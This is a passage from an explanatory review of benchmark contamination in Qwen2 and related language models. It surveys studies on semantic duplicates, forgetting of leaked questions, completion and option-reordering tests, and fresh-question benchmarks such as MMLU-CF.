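A semantic duplicate can differ much more from the original wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for semantic duplicates in all of the post-training data and 1 percent of the pre-training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. A separate model turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each test question, the group took the training texts with the closest embeddings and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify them as duplicates or non-duplicates. In a check against human labels, Gemini misclassified at most 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates.

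Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76 percent of the problems in a Codeforces test set. The group then ran published filters on the duplicate pairs. A 13-gram filter like the one used for GPT-3 removed 6.1 percent of the Codeforces pairs and 0.1 percent of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together removed 10.9 percent and 0.6 percent, respectively. The group did not test an LCS filter like the Qwen team's.

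These figures depend on a broad definition of a duplicate. The group counted a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve its task would be enough to solve the test question. Under this definition, 43 percent of the MBPP pairs and 63 percent of the Codeforces pairs had different problem statements and shared only an algorithm. MBPP includes tasks such as computing the volume of a sphere, which any large collection of code will cover, and many people would call that ordinary learning material. Singh's group made a similar point about factual questions, which a model can answer only if the facts appear in its training data.

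To see whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger's group fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. The group used MBPP and the murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning test. The mysteries come from a program that builds a logical skeleton and has a language model write a story around it, so the researchers could generate new stories from the old skeletons. As a control, they also fine-tuned the model on training texts that were close to the test questions but weren't duplicates.

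| Fine-tuned on | MuSR, trained half | MuSR, other half | MBPP, trained half | MBPP, other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 66.0 | – | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | – | 48.8 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on questions whose duplicates it had never seen. Similar texts that weren't duplicates made little difference, so the topic alone does not explain the improvement. But on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered the score by more than 8 points. ZebraLogic was a poor test, however, because Olmo 3 had already trained on exact copies of about half of it, which the Olmo team's decontamination had missed.

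Spiesberger's group calls the MuSR pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves on one benchmark without improving at the underlying skill. The evidence that the skill didn't improve is weak. Scores on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, barely changed, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it throughout. Duplicates of MBPP problems also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3 to 67.0, which looks like a real improvement in programming. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the fine-tuning, and MuSR scores were 4 to 5 points lower when a weaker model wrote them, so some of the gain probably came from good examples of reasoning.

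### Gains that a clean subset hides

The improvement on the other half of MuSR is a serious problem for the Qwen team's method, whatever its cause. If leaks also raise scores on questions that did not leak, the clean-subset score rises too, and subtracting it hides much of the leaks' effect.

A second experiment by Spiesberger's group makes it possible to calculate how much. The group fine-tuned base versions of Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of them replaced by semantic duplicates of half of the MuSR mysteries. Each of these 125 mysteries had four duplicates, matching the rate the group had estimated for MBPP in Olmo's data. The scores below were measured after ten passes through the data. The last two columns are calculated from the group's figures and assume a search that flags exactly the half with duplicates.

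| Model | With duplicates: trained / other half | Without duplicates: same halves | Estimated performance gain | Actual inflation of the full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 69.4 / 62.4 | 52.5 / 51.0 | 3.5 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.6 / 68.9 | 60.4 / 59.0 | 2.4 | 11.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 77.6 / 74.7 | 62.3 / 63.3 | 1.5 | 13.4 |

Even with perfect flagging, a clean-subset comparison would have revealed only 1.5 to 3.5 points of a 12-to-14-point inflation. The small changes in most of the Qwen2 table are therefore compatible with a much larger effect.

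This result doesn't show that Qwen2's scores are inflated by a similar amount. The rate of duplication for each mystery may be realistic, but together the duplicates made up 5 percent of the fine-tuning data, which is a lot for one benchmark. The group had also found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo data it searched. The mysteries follow one pattern, so training on some should help with the rest more than it would on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Olmo 3 showed no benefit on the other half after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

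### Whether leaks fade

Fine-tuning experiments add leaked test questions at the very end of training. A test question in Qwen2's pre-training data may have been followed by trillions of tokens of other text, and a model can forget text from early in training. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* by inserting benchmark questions into the pre-training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. The leaked questions inflated scores when models were trained on roughly 20 tokens per parameter, the amount given by the Chinchilla rule. With more than five times as much data, the models could forget even questions that had appeared 144 times.

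This is the best experimental support for the Qwen team's conclusion. Qwen2-7B trained on about 1,000 tokens per parameter, far beyond that point, and Qwen2-72B trained on about 97, very close to it. The largest Llama model in Singh's study trained on about 22, which may be one reason its estimated gains were so large. Singh's group also found that when they ignored matches that occurred only once in the training data, they missed questions with a real gain, as one would expect if the model had forgotten little.

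The result may not fully apply to a 72-billion-parameter model, since larger models memorise more easily. It also doesn't apply to leaks in the post-training data, which is used last in training. The Qwen team searched both the pre-training and post-training data, but the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) gives a single percentage for each benchmark, so readers can't tell how many of the matches came from post-training.

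## What tests on the released Qwen models found

Anyone can download the Qwen models, so outside researchers can look for signs of leaked questions in how a model behaves. They mostly use three kinds of test:

| Test | What a positive result can show | What a negative result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Completion: give the model the start of a test question and see whether it writes the rest word for word | The question was in the training data, if the ending is too long or unusual to guess. This doesn't show that the score went up. | Very little. The model may have seen a reworded question, or seen the original too rarely to recite it. |
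| Fresh questions: compare scores on an old benchmark and on newly written questions | The old score overstates the model's skill, if the new questions are equally hard. Leaks could be the cause, but so could heavy practice on similar questions. | The skill carries over to new questions, even if some old ones leaked. |
| Altered forms: compare the probability a model gives a question as published with the probability it gives altered versions | The model knows the published form, if that form isn't simply the more natural one. | The model probably didn't see the published form many times. It may have seen another form. |

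In their Stanford survey, Zhang and colleagues add that such tests often work only if a question appeared enough times in the training data, and that a developer could train a model not to reveal what it was trained on.

Reformatting test data can hide a leak. The developers of Aquila2, another Chinese model family, accidentally trained it on the entire GSM8K test set. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, had the 34-billion-parameter version predict short stretches of those questions and solutions, and it did poorly. The model kept writing "The answer is" where the published solutions have a row of # signs, probably because the developers had reformatted the data.

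Xu and colleagues also tested the first generation of Qwen models, the predecessors of Qwen2. They joined each question to its solution, cut the text at five random places and asked the model for the next five tokens at each. Qwen-1.8B predicted all five continuations correctly for 223 GSM8K training examples, 67 MATH training examples and 25 MATH test problems. The test problems are more worrying because developers may legitimately train on the training examples, but those 25 were less than 1 percent of the test problems sampled.

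### Reciting math questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran a harder completion test on Qwen2's successors. They gave each model the first 60 percent of a question and counted how often it wrote the rest exactly. MATH-500 is a selection of 500 MATH test problems, and AMC and AIME are American math competitions. The figures are percentages, and all four models are base models:

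| Benchmark | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 43.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 48.2 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some endings are easy to guess, which may be how Llama completed 3.8 percent of MATH-500 questions. But when given only the first 40 percent of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2 percent of them, compared with 0.6 percent for Llama. Qwen models completed no questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen2.5. They should have completed some if they were just better at guessing how math questions end. This is very strong evidence that many MATH-500 and AMC questions were in the training data.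 A benchmark can be public for years without a model learning to recite it, as with MinervaMath, which dates from 2022.

The Qwen3 results also show that a model can have a low completion rate even if its training data contained the questions. The chat version of Qwen3-14B completed only 7.4 percent of the MATH-500 questions and none of the AMC questions. Chat training can't remove text from the base model's training data, so it must have made the model less likely to recite that text. The completion rate also rose with size, from 21.8 percent for the 4-billion-parameter base model to 43.6 percent for the 14-billion-parameter one.

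Wu and colleagues did not test Qwen2, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. Qwen2.5 trained on more than twice as much text as Qwen2, and Qwen2.5-Math had extra math training, which may be why it recited so much more than the general model. Still, the Qwen team used the same filter for both generations, and Qwen2.5-7B would have been very unlikely to recite a fifth of MATH-500 if that filter had caught every full copy. The same failure could have affected Qwen2, which makes it harder to dismiss most of the 31.7 percent of MATH questions flagged for Qwen2 as false positives.

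### From reciting to scoring

A model can memorise a question without being able to answer it. Given the first 80 percent of each of the 30 AIME 2024 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 17. But it answered only 4 correctly when it had the full text, so it failed to solve at least 13 of the 17 it could complete.

Its scores on the two AIME years don't show whether leaked questions helped. With one attempt per question, it solved four problems from 2024 and five from 2025. Over 16 attempts, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, it averaged 18.3 percent on 2024 and 6.9 percent on 2025. This drop may be due to harder problems in 2025 rather than leaks from 2024. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also fell, from 5.4 to 0.4 percent, and the base version of Llama had recited none of the 2024 questions when given their first 60 percent.

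Wu's group also checked how often models gave the right answer to a MATH-500 question after seeing only part of it. The last column below is calculated from the group's figures.

| Model | Correct with full question | Correct with first 60% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6% | 30.8% | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 31.8% | 0.38 |
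| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8% | 31.2% | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6% | 15.0% | 0.34 |

The group mainly compared Qwen with the base Llama model, which answered 2.4 percent of the shortened questions. But that model answered only 1.6 percent of the full ones, so it would have failed with or without the missing text. Llama's chat version is a fairer comparison, and the Qwen chat models did only slightly better in relative terms. Qwen2.5-Math-7B stands out much more. However, a model that can reproduce the missing part of a question can then solve the whole problem in the ordinary way. The group found coherent reasoning in the answers it inspected and suspected that published solutions had leaked too. Some probably had, but a correct solution looks much the same whether the model memorized it or worked it out.

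### Training with meaningless rewards

Wu and colleagues had started from a puzzling result in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Rulin Shao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Wu's group reproduced this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse. They considered whether Qwen had memorised the test or was so good at math that almost any training helped.

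To separate them, the group wrote a program, RandomCalculation, that generates new arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps. The answers often have many decimals, so the group gave partial credit for close answers. For a model's answer a and the correct answer b, the reward was:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 10 and the model answers 10.4, the reward is 1 − 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.78. The group trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the longer problems. When the group reversed the rewards, performance collapsed.

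The group concluded that memorisation explained the gains on MATH-500. It also proposed that random rewards tend to strengthen whatever the model already strongly prefers, because the training algorithm limits how much one update can change a token's probability. With a limit of 20 percent, a token at 0.5 can move only between 0.4 and 0.6. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the limit never restricts an increase. On MATH-500, Qwen gave high probabilities to the numbers in its answers, while on ten-step arithmetic its probabilities were more spread out.

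This mechanism doesn't require memorisation, since a model can also be confident because it knows how to solve a problem. Shao's group had offered an explanation of this kind, that the training brings out useful habits Qwen already has, such as reasoning in code. Part of the gain also came from formatting. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6 percent on MATH-500 with the standard chat format and 72.2 percent without it, so training that only taught it to handle the format could add about 20 points. New competition problems would have been a better control than long decimal arithmetic, which is a very different kind of task.

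Later work mostly supports the memorisation explanation but does not rule out the other one. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same contamination pattern in Qwen3-8B as in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and no memorisation effect in Llama or OLMo. It also found a marginal gain on LiveMathBench after training with meaningless rewards, and attributed the gain to changes such as more standard solution formats. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) interprets Wu's result as showing that a model can get better at returning an answer without getting better at solving new problems. Wu's paper does not include a response from the Qwen team.

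### Fresh questions for Qwen2

Newly written grade-school math problems would be a good check on Qwen2's GSM8K score. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes such a set, GSM1k, but reports no results for any Qwen model. GSM1k has 1,205 human-written problems that match GSM8K's in the number of steps and the size of the answers. Annotators who tried to pick out the one new problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8 percent of the time, barely more than chance.

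Even with this matching, the results were hard to interpret. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 6.2 points lower on the new problems with one prompt and 2.3 points lower with another. Models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test text tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. The researchers suspected that some developers had trained on similar problems or chosen the version of a model that did best on GSM8K, neither of which requires leaked test questions.

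There is a fresh-question comparison for Qwen2 on MMLU. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, collected multiple-choice questions from public websites, reworded them, shuffled the options and kept 10,000 as a private test set:

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-CF | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 82.3 | 63.7 | 18.6 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 82.0 | 68.9 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 86.3 | 68.8 | 17.5 |
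| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 85.3 | 71.6 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 70.5 | 58.1 | 12.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 68.4 | 57.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 37.9 | 38.3 | none |

Leaks don't explain most of these drops, because the researchers deliberately chose harder questions and replaced one option with "None of the other choices" in about half of them. Of the 14.6 points GPT-4o lost, 8.2 came from the new questions before any changes, 1.9 from rewording them and shuffling the options, and 4.5 from the replaced options.

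Comparing models removes some of this problem. Qwen2-72B had the largest drop of the nine open models with more than 50 billion parameters, and its 0.3-point lead over Llama-3-70B became a 5.2-point deficit. With 10,000 questions, chance can't explain that deficit, but either inflated MMLU scores or difficulty with the "None of the other choices" option could. Llama-3.3-70B dropped almost as much as Qwen2-72B, and Qwen2-7B did only 1.3 points worse than Llama-3-8B by this measure. The result gives reason to distrust the narrow MMLU lead but is weak evidence of a leak.

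### Reordered answer options

In *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024) tested Qwen2 more directly. Four answer options can be arranged in 24 orders. If a model has never seen the question and no order is more natural than the others, the published order should be the most probable about 1 time in 24, or 4.2 percent of the time. The group flagged a question whenever the published order was the most probable. A second version, meant for leaks with shuffled options, flagged a question if any order was unusually probable.

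The group ranked 35 open models by the second version. Qwen2-72B came first on MMLU, though the gaps between models were small, and second on C-Eval. These rankings deserve little weight, because when the group trained Qwen2-7B once on 500 known questions, the second version was right 49.5 percent of the time, about as good as a coin toss. After ten passes, its accuracy rose to 84.8 percent.

The first version is better, but the group's error rates imply that it flagged 15 to 20 percent of the MMLU questions the group had not used to train Llama 2, far above 4.2 percent. Llama 2 may have seen some of those questions earlier, or the published order of the options may often be the natural one, for example when they are numbers listed from smallest to largest.

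*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (Hidayat, Al Kautsar et al., 2025) also found the most signs of leakage on MMLU in a Qwen model, Qwen2.5-7B. Its test flagged a question if the model could reproduce even one answer option, which is easy when the options are short. The test worked well in simulations, but the models in them had trained on each leaked question ten times.

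The clearest result for Qwen2 concerns CMB, a set of Chinese medical exam questions that the Qwen team did not include in its contamination analysis. The first version of the test by Ni and colleagues flagged 42 percent of CMB for Qwen2-72B. Chance would account for only about 1 percent, because CMB questions have five options and so 120 possible orders. The Qwen models' rates were almost ten times those of other models, so a general preference for natural orders can't explain them either. Qwen2-72B had very probably seen many of these questions in their published form.

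On CMMLU, where Qwen2 had a large lead, the same test flagged only about 4 percent of questions for all models, as expected by chance. By comparison, it had flagged 26 percent of CMMLU questions after Qwen2-7B was trained on them once. The test should therefore have detected a recent leak of the whole benchmark in its published order, although the models could have forgotten questions they saw only early in training.
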